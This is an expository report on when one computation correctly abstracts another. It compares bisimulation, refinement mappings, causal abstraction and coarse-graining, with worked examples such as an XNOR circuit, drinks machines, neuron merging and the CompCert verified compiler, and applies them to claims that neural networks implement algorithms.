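# When One Computation Correctly Abstracts Another: Bisimulation, Refinement, Causal Abstraction and Coarse-Graining Compared

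## What does it mean for one computation to abstract another?

An abstraction of a computation is a description that leaves out detail but is still true of the original. Pseudocode abstracts a program, and assembly code abstracts the switching of bits in hardware. Computer scientists, causal modellers and physicists have each worked out, largely separately, what "still true" requires. Their answers now matter to people who study neural networks and want to say that a network "implements" an algorithm a person can read, even though it consists of learned numbers instead of written instructions.

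Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, trained a small network on a puzzle called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the right answer is "yes" when both pairs match or when neither does. For example, the answer is "yes" for two triangles followed by two squares, and also for a triangle and a square followed by a circle and a star, because neither pair matches. The network learned to answer perfectly, and the paper also claims that it "truly implements a symbolic, tree-structured algorithm", meaning that it computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results.

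Psychologists have used the puzzle to test abstract thought. Humans and chimpanzees can solve it, but pigeons and most other primates tested have not. Some theorists held that neural networks could never generalise correctly on such tasks, so it matters what the network is doing internally.

To judge whether the claim is true, we need a definition of "implements" that someone could check. Perfect answers are not enough, since a network that had memorised a table of answers would give them too. Sometimes a network's architecture helps settle the question. *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (2020) describes a network that applies one set of pretrained weights three times, once to each pair and once to the two results, so its design keeps the pairs separate until the last comparison. The 2023 network had no such design, and inspecting its weights does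 not settle the question.

### Two ways to write down a computation

One way to describe a computation is as a machine that moves through states in steps. *Research agenda* (Jenner, 2023) gives a general version. The machine has a set M of memory states, a function f that takes each state to the next, and a test for whether the run has finished. Two more functions turn an input into a starting state and the final state into an output. For a Turing machine, the memory state is the tape plus the machine's internal register, and for a finite automaton, it is the current state plus the input still to come.

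The other way is as a causal model, which is a set of variables, each with a function that computes it from certain other variables, called its parents. Running the model starts with the variables that have no parents and works forward. Causal models also give a precise definition of an intervention, which overrides how a variable is computed, most simply by fixing its value, and leaves the other functions unchanged. Running the altered model shows what would have happened under that intervention. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue that anyone who gives a computational explanation is committed to some causal model, if only implicitly.

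Most computations can be described either as machines or as causal models. Jenner turns a circuit into a machine whose memory state lists every node's value, with "undefined" for the nodes not yet reached, and each step fills in one node. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, turn bubble sort, a program that loops, into a causal model by giving each pass through the list its own row of variables. The question about a machine is whether a simpler machine can match its behaviour as it runs, while the question about a causal model is whether a simpler model predicts the results of interventions. Work on neural networks mostly uses the causal form. *Parasite Features* (2026), for example, treats both the network and the hypothesised algorithm as causal models and examines when the two are equivalent.

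If L is the detailed system (the low-level model) and H is the simple description (the high-level model), then "L implements H" and "H abstracts L" describe the same relation. Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation this way. They also point out that L and H are both mathematical models, so anyone who says that a brain implements an algorithm first has to supply a causal model of the brain. This step takes almost no work for an artificial network, because its weights and functions already amount to a causal model.

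### The abstraction map and the commuting condition

To say that H is true of L, we have to specify which high-level state each low-level state corresponds to. The abstraction map τ does this by sending each state m of L to a state τ(m) of H. It usually sends many low-level states to the same high-level state, which loses the detail that distinguishes them.

An arbitrary map of this kind could ignore what the computation does. The commuting condition ties it to the dynamics. If f is the low-level step and g is the high-level step, then for every low-level state m,

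τ(f(m)) = g(τ(m)).

Stepping and then abstracting must give the same result as abstracting and then stepping. As a picture:

```
               f
      m  ------------->  f(m)
      |                   |
    τ |                   | τ
      v                   v
     τ(m) ------------>  τ(f(m)) = g(τ(m))
               g
```

For the square to commute, taking the low-level step f and then applying τ must give the same result as applying τ and then taking the high-level step g. If every high-level state is the image of some low-level state under τ, at most one g meets this condition. No g does when τ maps two low-level states to the same high-level state but maps their successors to different ones.

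Suppose a counter runs 0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0. Let τ record only whether the count is even or odd, and let the high-level step g swap even and odd.

| Count n | Next count f(n) | Step, then take the parity | Take the parity, then flip it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | odd | even, so odd |
| 1 | 2 | even | odd, so even |
| 2 | 3 | odd | even, so odd |
| 3 | 0 | even | odd, so even |

The last two columns agree in every row, so a two-state switch is a correct abstraction of the four-state counter. A different map calls 0 and 1 "low" and 2 and 3 "high". From 0 the counter moves to 1, which is still low, but from 1 it moves to 2, which is high. Knowing only that the counter is low is therefore not enough to determine whether it will be low or high next, so no high-level step exists and the map fails.

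The same square applies to more than steps in time. For causal models, the horizontal arrows are causal mechanisms. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) requires that applying the low-level mechanisms and then mapping up give the same result as mapping up first and then applying the high-level mechanisms. In *Abstractions as morphisms between (co)algebras*, Jenner uses addition for the horizontal arrows and decimal approximation for the vertical ones. In that case, the condition can fail by a small amount. If we round to whole numbers, 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 rounds to 1, but rounding first gives 0 + 0 = 0.

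Jenner expects most abstractions people use in practice to be leaky in this way, so a full theory has to handle approximate agreement. A second gap is that the square pairs each low-level step with exactly one high-level step, whereas a machine that simulates another typically takes many steps for each step of its target.

### Why the condition is not enough

Four states can be sorted into groups in fifteen ways. For the counter, only three of these satisfy the commuting condition, and parity is one of them. The other two put each state in its own group or all the states in one group. They are useless as abstractions because they satisfy the condition for every system.

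The square commutes in two trivial cases. In one, τ changes nothing, so the abstraction is the whole system again, with g equal to f. In the other, τ sends every state to a single high-level state, which carries no information about the original and which g maps to itself. Jenner proposes two further requirements to rule these cases out. The abstraction should be as small as possible by some measure of size or complexity, which excludes the full copy, and it should help to predict whatever aspects of the output one cares about, which excludes the single state. Jenner concedes that both goals are vague and that much of the difficulty now lies in making them precise.

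It does, as another example from the same agenda shows. Let τ map each memory state to the output that the run will eventually produce, and let g leave that output unchanged. The square commutes because taking another step doesn't change the eventual output. This "black box" abstraction predicts the output without error. It is also minimal in one natural sense, since any abstraction that predicts the output must draw at least the same distinctions. But it reveals nothing about the process, because τ has to finish the computation itself to map the current state to its abstract counterpart.

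So the commuting condition alone does not pick out good abstractions, and also requiring the abstraction to be small and predictive does not obviously fix this. Some restriction on τ itself seems necessary, especially since Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm.

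### Same behaviour, different process

The black box abstraction keeps a system's behaviour, meaning what an observer can see from outside, and discards its internal process. Two programs can have the same behaviour but different processes, as merge sort and bubble sort do. Given the list 4, 2, 3, 1, merge sort splits it in half, sorts the halves into 2, 4 and 1, 3, and then merges them. It does not compare the 4 with the 3 or the 1 until both halves are sorted. Bubble sort compares neighbours from left to right and swaps any pair in the wrong order, so its first pass moves the 4 past the other three numbers and leaves 2, 3, 1, 4. Both programs end with 1, 2, 3, 4, and they agree on every other list too. A black box description of either program therefore includes the fact that it sorts, but leaves out whether it sorts each half before comparing numbers across the halves, which only merge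 sort does.

Yanofsky (2010), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, distinguishes programs, algorithms and functions. Many programs express one algorithm, and many algorithms compute one function. A program's behaviour determines which function it computes, but claims about its internal process concern the algorithm, where the boundaries are less firm. For example, the definition of merge sort in *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) leaves open which half comes first, so a program may sort the left half first, the right half first, or both at once. These programs pass through different states, but most people would still call all of them merge sort. People do not always agree on such cases, as *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) argues, and Yanofsky accepts that the decision is partly subjective and that different purposes call for different answers. A formal definition of abstraction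 has to settle which programs count as the same, and different fields have probably settled this differently.

Jenner's reason for caring about process as well as behaviour is practical. Jenner grants that a short, readable program guaranteed to behave almost exactly like a large network would be very useful even if it worked in a completely different way, but the guarantee is hard to get. Jenner hypothesizes that, for complicated systems, the most practical way to find a description that holds across many inputs is to approximate the internal structure. Jenner presents this as plausible, without much argument.

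### The XNOR circuit

The hierarchical equality puzzle reduces to a circuit small enough to check by hand. XNOR is a logic gate that returns 1 when its two inputs are equal and 0 when they differ. The circuit has four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1, and three gates:

- B1 = XNOR(A1, A2)
- B2 = XNOR(A3, A4)
- C = XNOR(B1, B2)

```
   A1    A2      A3    A4
     \  /          \  /
      B1            B2
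         \        /
          \      /
             C
```

B1 records whether the first pair matches, B2 records whether the second pair matches, and C gives the answer. On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the first pair matches and the second does not, so B1 = 1, B2 = 0 and C = 0. If we intervene to fix B2 at 1, the output changes to C = 1, although A3 and A4 still differ. The circuit predicts the effects of such interventions as well as the outputs for ordinary inputs. The claim about the trained network means that this circuit, or its equivalent for more than two kinds of object, abstracts the network.

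Behaviour alone cannot establish that. Over the sixteen possible inputs, C is 1 exactly when an even number of the inputs are 1. The counter from earlier therefore always gives the same answer as the circuit if it starts at 0, reads the inputs from left to right, adds one for each input that is 1, and answers yes when the final count is even. After two inputs, the parity of its count records whether A1 equals A2, but the count never records whether A3 equals A4. The description "computes two equalities and compares them" thus fits the counter only in part, and whether it counts as a correct abstraction depends on the definition used.

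### Four traditions

Concurrency theory, the study of systems that interact as they run, uses bisimulation: a relation between the states of two systems in which each side can match every step of the other and end in related states. Program verification uses refinement, in which the specification allows everything the detailed program can do. Causal modelling uses causal abstraction, which requires interventions on the detailed model to have the effects the simple model predicts, once τ has translated them. Physics uses coarse-graining, which replaces detailed states with groups of states or summary quantities such as temperature. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) applies the commuting condition there too, requiring that transitions in the fine and coarse descriptions agree under the map between them.

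## What does bisimulation require?

Bisimulation grew out of a problem in proving programs correct. Programmers often store data in a form that runs fast but is hard to reason about. For example, a program that replaces every "o" in "foo" with "bar" may work on character arrays, although its task is easier to state for strings. According to *where simulation came from* (2025), Robin Milner described such a program in a handwritten 1970 memo as simulating "the ideal program that never got written". If the ideal program is correct and the real one can be shown to simulate it, then the real one is correct too.

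Milner (1971), in *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs*, called two programs equivalent if each simulates the other. This equivalence does not depend on how the programs represent data or control the order of their steps, and Milner described the resulting classes of programs as approximations to algorithms. Park (1981), in *Concurrency and Automata on Infinite Sequences*, set the stricter requirement that a single relation be a simulation in both directions. Sangiorgi (2011), in *Origins of bisimulation and coinduction*, recounts how logicians and set theorists reached the same idea at about the same time.

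### The definitions

A labelled transition system consists of a set S of states, a set Act of actions, and a relation → ⊆ S × Act × S of possible steps. *Operational methods in semantics* (2025) compares it to an automaton without initial or final states. We write s –a→ s′ when the system can go from s to s′ by doing a. The system is nondeterministic if some state has two different successors under the same action. A trace of s is a sequence of actions that the system can perform starting from s, and two states are trace equivalent if they have the same traces.

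A relation R between states is a simulation if, whenever s R t and s –a→ s′, there is a state t′ with t –a→ t′ and s′ R t′. That is, t can match any step of s, and the states they reach are again related. R is a bisimulation if it also meets this condition in reverse, so that s can match any step of t. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates them. We can prove this by writing down a set of pairs that includes the two states and checking the single steps from each pair, without following a whole run.

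Bisimulation uses one relation for both directions, which is stricter than requiring two separate simulations. Suppose one machine can do *a* and then *b*, and a second can do the same but can also do *a* and stop. Each simulates the other, because a stopped state has no steps to match, but they are not bisimilar. If the second machine does *a* and stops, the first can match that only with its one *a* step, after which it can do *b* and the stopped machine cannot.

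A bisimulation can relate one state to several others, so it does not have to be a function. *Relational Dualities and Bisimulation* (2026) relates two buffers that each hold one number, one with two internal slots and the other with three. Each full state of one buffer is related to every full state of the other that holds the same number. An abstraction map τ is a function that sends each state to exactly one high-level state. The largest bisimulation on a single system gives such a map, because it sorts the states into groups and τ can send each state to its group. *AI in a vat* (2025) proves a matching result for world models, the simulated environments in which developers can test an AI agent: a map correctly reduces one model to another exactly when the groups of states it merges form a bisimulation.

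### Two machines with the same traces

The standard example has two machines, with a standing for inserting a coin, b for taking coffee and c for taking tea.

```
        p0                     q0
        | a                 a /  \ a
        p1                   q1    q2
     b /  \ c              b |      | c
      p2    p3               q3    q4
```

After taking a coin, the first machine offers both drinks. The second offers only one, and the coin step determines which. Both machines have the same traces (the empty sequence, a, ab and ac), so a list of possible purchases cannot distinguish them. But a customer who pays and wants tea can always get it from the first machine, while the second may not offer it.

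The two machines are not bisimilar. Suppose some bisimulation relates p0 and q0. The second machine can move from q0 to q1 on a, and the first can match this only by moving to p1, so the relation must also include the pair p1 and q1. But p1 has a c step and q1 has none, so the relation is not a bisimulation. The first machine does simulate the second, because it can match a move to either q1 or q2 by moving to p1, and from there it can match every step the second machine takes.

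Hennessy and Milner, in *Algebraic laws for nondeterminism and concurrency* (1985), explained why such differences matter in general. A concurrent program may communicate with its environment repeatedly, so a function from inputs to outputs does not naturally capture its meaning, which also depends on what the program can still do partway through a run.

### Finding the groups by refinement

Partition refinement is an algorithm that finds the largest bisimulation on a finite system. It starts with all the states in one group and keeps splitting groups until, for every action, the steps from any two states in the same group lead to the same set of groups. For the two drinks machines, the algorithm runs as follows.

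| Round | Groups | Reason for the split |
|---|---|---|
| Start | all nine states together | |
| 1 | {p0, q0}, {p1}, {q1}, {q2}, {p2, p3, q3, q4} | different actions available |
| 2 | {p0}, {q0}, {p1}, {q1}, {q2}, {p2, p3, q3, q4} | a leads from p0 to {p1}, but from q0 to {q1} and {q2} |
| 3 | no change | |

The two starting states end up in different groups, which confirms that they are not bisimilar. The four final states are bisimilar to each other because none of them has any outgoing transitions.

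Paige and Tarjan's well-known algorithm for finding bisimilar states takes time proportional to m log n for m transitions and n states. This is fast for small systems, but programs with arithmetic can have an enormous or infinite number of states. In *Branching Bisimulation Learning*, Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues (2025) train a decision tree on a sample of transitions to sort states into groups. A solver then searches the whole system for a transition that breaks the required condition. If it finds one, they add it to the sample and retrain the tree. If it proves that none exists, the groups are correct for every state.

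### What bisimilar states agree on

Hennessy and Milner's theorem describes exactly which properties bisimilar states share. It uses a small logic whose formulas consist of "true", "not", "and", and one further construction, ⟨a⟩φ. A state satisfies ⟨a⟩φ if it has some a step to a state that satisfies φ. The formula

⟨a⟩(⟨b⟩true ∧ ⟨c⟩true)

means "it is possible to do a and reach a state where both b and c are possible". It holds at p0 and fails at q0.

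The theorem is that, when each state has only finitely many successors under each action, two states are bisimilar if and only if they satisfy the same formulas. Bisimilar states satisfy the same formulas even without this condition, but the converse needs it. To see why, suppose that s and t satisfy the same formulas and that s –a→ s′. If none of the a-successors t1, …, tn of t satisfied the same formulas as s′, we could pick for each ti a formula φi that holds at s′ and fails at ti. Then ⟨a⟩(φ1 ∧ … ∧ φn) would hold at s and fail at t, which contradicts the assumption. With infinitely many successors, the conjunction would be infinite, which the logic does not allow.

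The converse can then fail. Suppose one state has, for every n, a branch on which the system does the action a exactly n times, and another state has all the same branches plus one on which it does a forever. Each formula depends on only a fixed number of steps, so no formula separates the two states. They are still not bisimilar, because the first state can match a step onto the endless branch only with a step onto a branch that eventually stops.

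### When several steps count as one

The definition so far matches single steps with single steps, which is too strict when a detailed program takes many steps for each step of its description. Weak bisimulation relaxes this requirement by treating some actions as internal. This report writes i for an internal action, instead of the usual τ, to avoid confusion with the abstraction map. Either side may match a visible step a of the other with zero or more i steps, then a, then zero or more i steps. It may match an i step with zero or more i steps.

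Branching bisimulation also requires that the i steps before the a step pass only through states still related to the one the other side is leaving. *An Algebra of Transformers* (2026) proposes a formal language for transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, and uses branching bisimulation to hide internal operations and verify external behaviour.

Abate and colleagues label states instead of actions. A label records what an observer can see while the system is in that state. Their stutter-insensitive bisimulation divides the states into groups, and all states in a group must have the same label. For every infinite run from one state, each other state in its group must have a run that passes through the same groups in the same order. The runs may stay in each group for different numbers of steps.

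The four-state counter from the previous section shows what this changes. The grouping into "low" (0 and 1) and "high" (2 and 3) failed the commuting condition, but it is a stutter-insensitive bisimulation:

- from 0: (0, 1), (2, 3), (0, 1), …
- from 1: (1), (2, 3), (0, 1), …

Both runs alternate between low and high, so a switch that does the same is a correct abstraction in this weaker sense. The switch loses exact timing. For example, "the counter will be high after the next step" is true when the counter is at 1 and false when it is at 0, although both count as low. Except for formulas about the next step, the detailed system and its reduced version satisfy the same formulas of CTL*, a standard logic for claims such as "every run eventually reaches a high state".

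An implementation that may hang can still be weakly bisimilar to its specification. Suppose one program can do b at once but can also repeat an internal step i forever, while another simply does b. These programs are weakly bisimilar. The stutter-insensitive version of bisimulation distinguishes them if the states before and after b have different labels, because the simpler program has no run that stays in its initial state forever.

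### Why determinism removes the difference

Bisimulation distinguished the drinks machines only because q0 has two steps labelled a. In a deterministic system, where each state has at most one successor per action, states with the same traces are bisimilar.

To prove this, let R relate s and t whenever they have the same traces, and suppose s –a→ s′. Then a is a trace of s, so it is also a trace of t, and t has exactly one a-successor, t′. The traces of s′ are the sequences w for which a followed by w is a trace of s. The same holds for t′ and t, so s′ and t′ have the same traces and R relates them. Since R is symmetric, the same argument covers transitions from t, so R is a bisimulation. Park proved the corresponding result for deterministic finite automata, which bisimulate each other exactly when they accept the same language.

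An ordinary feed-forward network passes an input through its layers once and produces an output. If an observer can see only the input x and the output f(x), the network is a deterministic system whose longest traces have the form "x, then f(x)". Two such networks are therefore bisimilar exactly when they compute the same function, so checking bisimilarity is equivalent to comparing their outputs on every input.

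To compare the internal workings of two systems, we have to label their intermediate states, and whether the systems are bisimilar then depends on the labels. For example, the XNOR circuit and the counter of 1s always agree on the answer C, so they are bisimilar when only C is visible. If B1 (whether the first pair matches) is also visible, they are still bisimilar apart from differences in timing, because the counter's parity after two inputs determines B1.

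Making B2 (whether the second pair matches) visible changes the result, provided that the counter's labels depend only on its count. The counter ends at 2 on both 1, 1, 0, 0 and 1, 0, 1, 0, but B2 is 1 for the first sequence and 0 for the second. Earlier counts don't determine B2 either, because they leave out at least one member of the second pair. A label could still give the right value by comparing the unread inputs, but then the labelling would perform the computation that we wanted to attribute to the counter.

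Recurrent networks read a sequence one symbol at a time and can produce an output after each symbol, so an observer can see more of what they do. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) extracts a finite automaton from such a network by treating each vector of hidden activations as a state and recording where each input symbol leads. Two of these states are bisimilar when they give the same outputs now and after every possible continuation. Merging bisimilar states therefore simplifies the automaton without changing its outputs, but bisimulation still tests only behaviour.

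### Merging neurons

Prabhakar (2021), in *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction*, applied the idea to individual neurons instead of states of the whole network. The starting point was probabilistic bisimulation, which builds on the lumpability of Markov chains, as *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) explains. Prabhakar's NN-bisimulation sorts the neurons in each layer into groups. Two neurons may share a group only if they have

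- the same activation function,
- the same bias, and
- the same pre-sum from every group in the previous layer.

A pre-sum is the total weight that a neuron receives from a group. In Prabhakar's example, one neuron receives weights 1 and 3 from a group of two, and another receives 2 and 2, so both pre-sums are 4. The individual weights differ, but if the two neurons in the earlier group always have the same value v, both later neurons receive 4v, so we can replace each pair with a single neuron and connect the replacements with weight 4.

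If every input and output neuron stays in its own group, this argument applies to each layer in turn, and the reduced network computes exactly the same function. Prabhakar also proves that each layer meets the commuting condition, with merging as the abstraction map. Partition refinement finds the coarsest grouping, which gives the smallest network that this merging can produce.

A smaller network may still compute the same function. *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (2023) lists other exact reductions for networks with one hidden layer. For example, we can delete a neuron whose outgoing weight is zero, whatever its incoming weights are. NN-bisimulation can miss this reduction because it ignores outgoing weights when it compares neurons. NN-bisimulation is sufficient but not necessary for two networks to compute the same function.

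Exact matches between learned weights are also rare, so Prabhakar defined a version in which biases and pre-sums may differ by up to δ. The reduced network then makes errors, which can grow from layer to layer. For a network with k layers after the input, Prabhakar's derivation bounds the output error by

b × ((2a)^k − 1) / (2a − 1).

Here a is the number of neurons in the widest layer, times the largest absolute weight, times a constant that limits how steeply the activation function can change (1 for the common ReLU function). The term b is proportional to δ and also depends on the size of the input, the number of groups and how much the network can amplify its input. (The published theorem has 2/a where the derivation gives 2a.)

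The bound grows exponentially with depth. For a network with seven layers, a width of 50, a largest weight of 1 and ReLU activations, it is about a trillion times b, which is far too large to be useful. The approximate version also has no unique best grouping. A neuron may be within δ of two others that are not within δ of each other, so it could be grouped with either. Prabhakar left experiments to future work.

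Boldi, Velarde and Makse (2026) present a general theory for weighted graphs in *M-Fibration Theory with Applications to Weighted Graphs*. For neural networks, the theory merges neurons by essentially the same rule. They applied an approximate version to three trained image classifiers, with a tolerance ε scaled to the typical differences between neurons in a layer.

| Network | Tolerance ε | Units kept | Accuracy |
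|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 0 | 400 of 400 | 97.76% |
| | 0.4 | 305 | 97.53% |
| | 0.5 | 169 | 79.6% |
| Small convolutional, handwritten digits | 0 | 176 of 176 | 99.09% |
| | 0.4 | 166 | 98.89% |
| | 0.5 | 18 | 14.7% |
| VGG16, small colour photographs | 0 | 5,248 of 5,248 | 94.16% |
| | 0.35 | 3,233 | 90.18% |
| | 0.40 | 2,493 | 10.0% |

At zero tolerance, no units merged in any of the networks. Raising the tolerance at first removed some units with little loss of accuracy, but accuracy then collapsed suddenly, in the last case to the level of guessing among ten classes. Boldi and colleagues attribute the sharp drop to their worst-case criterion and report that accuracy declines more smoothly with less strict grouping methods. Even a successfully reduced network still consists of weighted sums, so merging neurons this way does not by itself produce a readable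 algorithm.

### Comparing outputs under the name of bisimulation

*Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (Xiang and Shao, 2022) uses the word "bisimulation" for a comparison of outputs alone. Two networks are approximately bisimilar with precision ε if their outputs differ by at most ε on every input in a chosen set. At ε = 0, they compute the same function on that set, as we would expect from the result for deterministic systems. A network that compares pairs and one that counts ones could therefore be bisimilar with ε = 0.

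The definition is still useful for checking safety. Xiang and Shao join the two networks into one whose output is the difference between theirs, and compute a bound on that output over the whole input set. If the smaller network stays more than ε away from every unsafe output, the larger network must be safe.

They tested this on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that uses 45 networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons. They compressed 27 of these to two hidden layers of 10 neurons and checked one safety property, with values of ε between 0.0013 and 0.1838. Checking the small networks proved 18 of the original networks safe. The other nine checks were inconclusive. Of those nine original networks, six were safe and three were unsafe.

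Checking all 27 originals took 2,238 seconds, while checking the compressed versions took 13 seconds. But the nine inconclusive cases still needed a full check, which took 1,792 seconds. The total saving was about 19%, not counting the time spent training the small networks and computing ε.

Later work has pursued the same kind of guarantee, mostly without calling it bisimulation. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) checked a small network against one with five layers of 1,024 neurons that had learned the motion of the Lorenz attractor, a standard chaotic system. The check used an error tolerance of 0.6 and took 89 hours. *SimCert* (2026) gives probabilistic guarantees instead of absolute ones, which allows tighter bounds on how far a compressed network differs from the original. Its implementation covers feed-forward networks, and the paper leaves recurrent networks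 and transformers for future work.

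## What does refinement in program verification require?

Refinement requires the specification to allow everything the program does. The program may do less than the specification allows, because a specification usually leaves some decisions to the programmer. Bisimulation is stricter, since it requires each of two systems to match every step of the other.

Abadi and Lamport (1991), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, divide each system's state into a visible part and an internal part. A behaviour is a sequence of visible states. If Beh(L) is the set of behaviours of the program L, and Beh(H) is the set that the specification H allows, then L refines H when

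Beh(L) ⊆ Beh(H).

For labelled transition systems, L refines H when every trace of L is also a trace of H, a condition called trace inclusion. The two drinks machines have the same traces, so each refines the other, although they are not bisimilar.

A program can refine a specification and still stop making progress if the specification is only a safety property, which says that something bad never happens. In *Prophecy Made Simple*, Lamport and Merz (2020) specify a clock that starts at 12 and moves to the next hour at each step. A clock that stops at 3 forever meets this specification because it never makes a forbidden move. Excluding it requires adding a liveness property, which says that something good eventually happens.

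Lamport and Merz also let a system take steps that leave the specification's variables unchanged. A clock that shows hours and minutes takes 59 such steps between changes of the hour, but it still refines a clock that shows only hours. Refinement can therefore relate a detailed program to a specification that takes far fewer steps, which the basic commuting condition does not allow.

### Checking one step at a time

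A program may have infinitely many behaviours, so we can rarely compare the two sets directly. Forward simulation replaces the comparison with conditions on single states and steps. In its simplest form, we choose a map τ from the program's states to the specification's states and check three things:

1. **Initial states:** τ sends every initial state of the program to an initial state of the specification.
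2. **Steps:** whenever the program can go from m to m′, the specification can go from τ(m) to τ(m′), unless these are the same state.
3. **Outputs:** m and τ(m) have the same visible part.

If all three conditions hold, we can apply τ to each state in a run of the program and get a run of the specification that looks the same from outside. The second condition is a looser form of the commuting condition, because the specification may have several possible next states and the program's step only has to lead to one of them.

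Abadi and Lamport call a map of this kind a refinement mapping and add a fourth condition to cover liveness. More generally, a forward simulation can be a relation, so one program state can correspond to several specification states.

As an example, suppose a specification describes a set of numbers and a program stores the set as a list.

| Operation | Specification, with set S | Program, with a list |
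|---|---|---|
| Start | S is empty | the list is empty |
| Add x | S becomes S ∪ {x} | put x at the front |
| Remove x | S becomes S \ {x} | delete every copy of x |
| Contains x? | yes if x is in S | search the list for x |
| Pick | return any member of S | return the first item |

Let τ map each list to the set of numbers in it, so [3, 5], [5, 3] and [3, 3, 5] all become {3, 5}. The empty list becomes the empty set, so the initial states match. Putting x at the front of a list adds x to its set, and deleting every copy of x removes x from its set, so both steps match. The outputs also meet the specification, because a search finds x exactly when x is in the set, and the first item, which "pick" returns, is always a member of the set. The program therefore refines the specification. The specification does not refine the program, because the specification allows "pick" to return any member,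 while the program always returns the one added most recently.

Now suppose that "remove" deletes only the first copy of x. Removing 3 from [3, 5, 3] leaves [5, 3], which still contains 3, so the step condition fails. We can repair the program by making "add" do nothing when x is already in the list. The step condition still fails at [3, 5, 3], but the program can no longer reach that list. As Lamport and Merz explain, the step condition has to hold only for reachable states. We can first prove the invariant that the list has no duplicates, by checking that this is true at the start and that every step preserves it. We then check the other conditions only for lists without duplicates.

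### History and prophecy variables

Sometimes a program refines its specification but no refinement mapping exists. In *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+*, Lamport and Merz (2017) describe a server that receives integers and reports whether each is the largest so far, the smallest so far, both or neither. The specification stores the set of all inputs, while the program stores only the minimum and maximum. Both always give the same replies. But the program stores the same minimum and maximum after the inputs 1, 9 as after 1, 9, 5, so no function of these two numbers can recover the specification's set.

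The solution is to add a history variable, which records past events without affecting anything else the program does. Here it records every input, and the mapping uses this record as the value of the specification's set. The variable is needed only for the proof, so the real program can omit it.

A history variable does not help when the program postpones a choice that its specification makes early. In Abadi and Lamport's example, a system displays ten arbitrary values in sequence. The specification chooses all ten before displaying any, while the program chooses each value as it displays it. Both produce the same visible behaviours, so each refines the other.

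Two bits are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose the specification chooses both bits at the start, stores them in a queue and removes each one as it displays it. After the program has displayed its first bit, τ must map its state to a specification state in which the queue already contains the second bit. Whichever bit the queue contains, the program may display the other one next, and the specification cannot match that step. Using a relation instead of a function does not help, because no single state of the specification can match both possible steps. Recording the program's past does not help either, because the past does not determine the second bit.

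Abadi and Lamport solved this problem with prophecy variables, which predict what the program will do. In the two-bit example, we add a variable p that starts as any of the four pairs of bits. Each step must display the first bit in p and then delete it. This does not change the visible behaviours, because every run of the original program matches some initial value of p. The mapping then sets the specification's queue equal to p.

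Such predictions can rule out behaviours that the program allows. Suppose a program counts upwards and may stop at any number or continue forever, and a prophecy variable predicts how many steps remain. Every prediction is a finite number, so adding the variable rules out the run that never stops. To prevent this, Abadi and Lamport allow only finitely many predictions for each program state.

Their main theorem says that these additions are enough under three conditions. If L refines H, then we can add history and prophecy variables to L, without changing its visible behaviour, so that a refinement mapping to H exists, provided that

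- the liveness requirement of L does not rule out any finite run that its steps allow,
- any finite part of a visible behaviour leaves only finitely many possibilities for the internal state of H, and
- whenever H forbids a complete behaviour, the visible part and some finite portion of the whole are enough to show it.

The theorem guarantees that suitable variables exist, but finding them can be hard. Lamport and Merz (2020) report that they never managed to define the original kind of prophecy variable for a realistic example. Their replacement predicts which of a given set of actions will happen next, and they find it much easier to use.

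A refinement proof does not show that a program computes its specification's internal variables, unless the mapping uses only the program's own state rather than a history variable. Suppose the specification is the XNOR circuit, which compares two pairs of bits. It reads one input at a time, and only the current input and the final answer are visible. The counter of 1s refines it because both always give the same answer. The counter's own state does not determine B2 (whether the second pair matches), but a history variable that records all the inputs does, so the proof succeeds even though the counter never computes B2.

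### A verified compiler

A compiler translates a program from a language such as C into instructions for a processor, and a bug in it can silently turn a correct program into an incorrect one. Leroy (2009), in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, describes CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C whose correctness proof a computer has checked. The theorem is a refinement statement. If the compiler produces a compiled program P from a source program S without reporting an error, and S can never "go wrong" (for instance, by reading outside an array), then

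Beh(P) ⊆ Beh(S).

A behaviour here consists of the program's inputs and outputs, and whether it terminates, runs forever or goes wrong. Leroy explains that requiring the source and compiled programs to have equal sets of behaviours would be too strong. The C language leaves open the order in which a program evaluates some expressions, and a compiler may choose one order. A compiler may also delete a division by zero whose result is unused, so that the compiled program does not crash where the source program would have.

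For the proof, Leroy restricted the source language to a deterministic version of C. The theorem requires everything the compiled program does to be possible for the source program, but the proof shows the converse, that the compiled program can match every step of the source program. This is sufficient because determinism gives each program exactly one behaviour in a given environment, so if the compiled program can reproduce the source program's behaviour, it cannot do anything else.

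Even a routine part of the compiler can need a subtle relation between states. A source program may use any number of variables, but a processor has only a few registers to hold them, so the compiler assigns several variables to one register. Leroy's relation requires a variable to equal the contents of its register only while the variable is "live", meaning that the program may still read its current value. Requiring equality at all times would make sharing impossible, and the values of variables that are not live can no longer affect the run.

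CompCert and its proof together took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. According to CompCert's *Context and motivations*, the proof covers about 90% of the compiler's algorithms. Users still have to trust the rest of the compiler, as well as Coq itself and the mathematical definitions of the source and target languages.

Independent testing suggests that the effort was worthwhile. Researchers tested compilers on randomly generated C programs and reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers. The 2011 development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which they found no wrong code, after about six years of processor time.

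### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, is a way to learn a few facts about a program, such as the range of its possible outputs, without writing a full specification. It runs the program on descriptions of sets of values instead of on individual values. Cousot (2024), in *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation*, describes the method as "sound (and sometimes complete) approximation".

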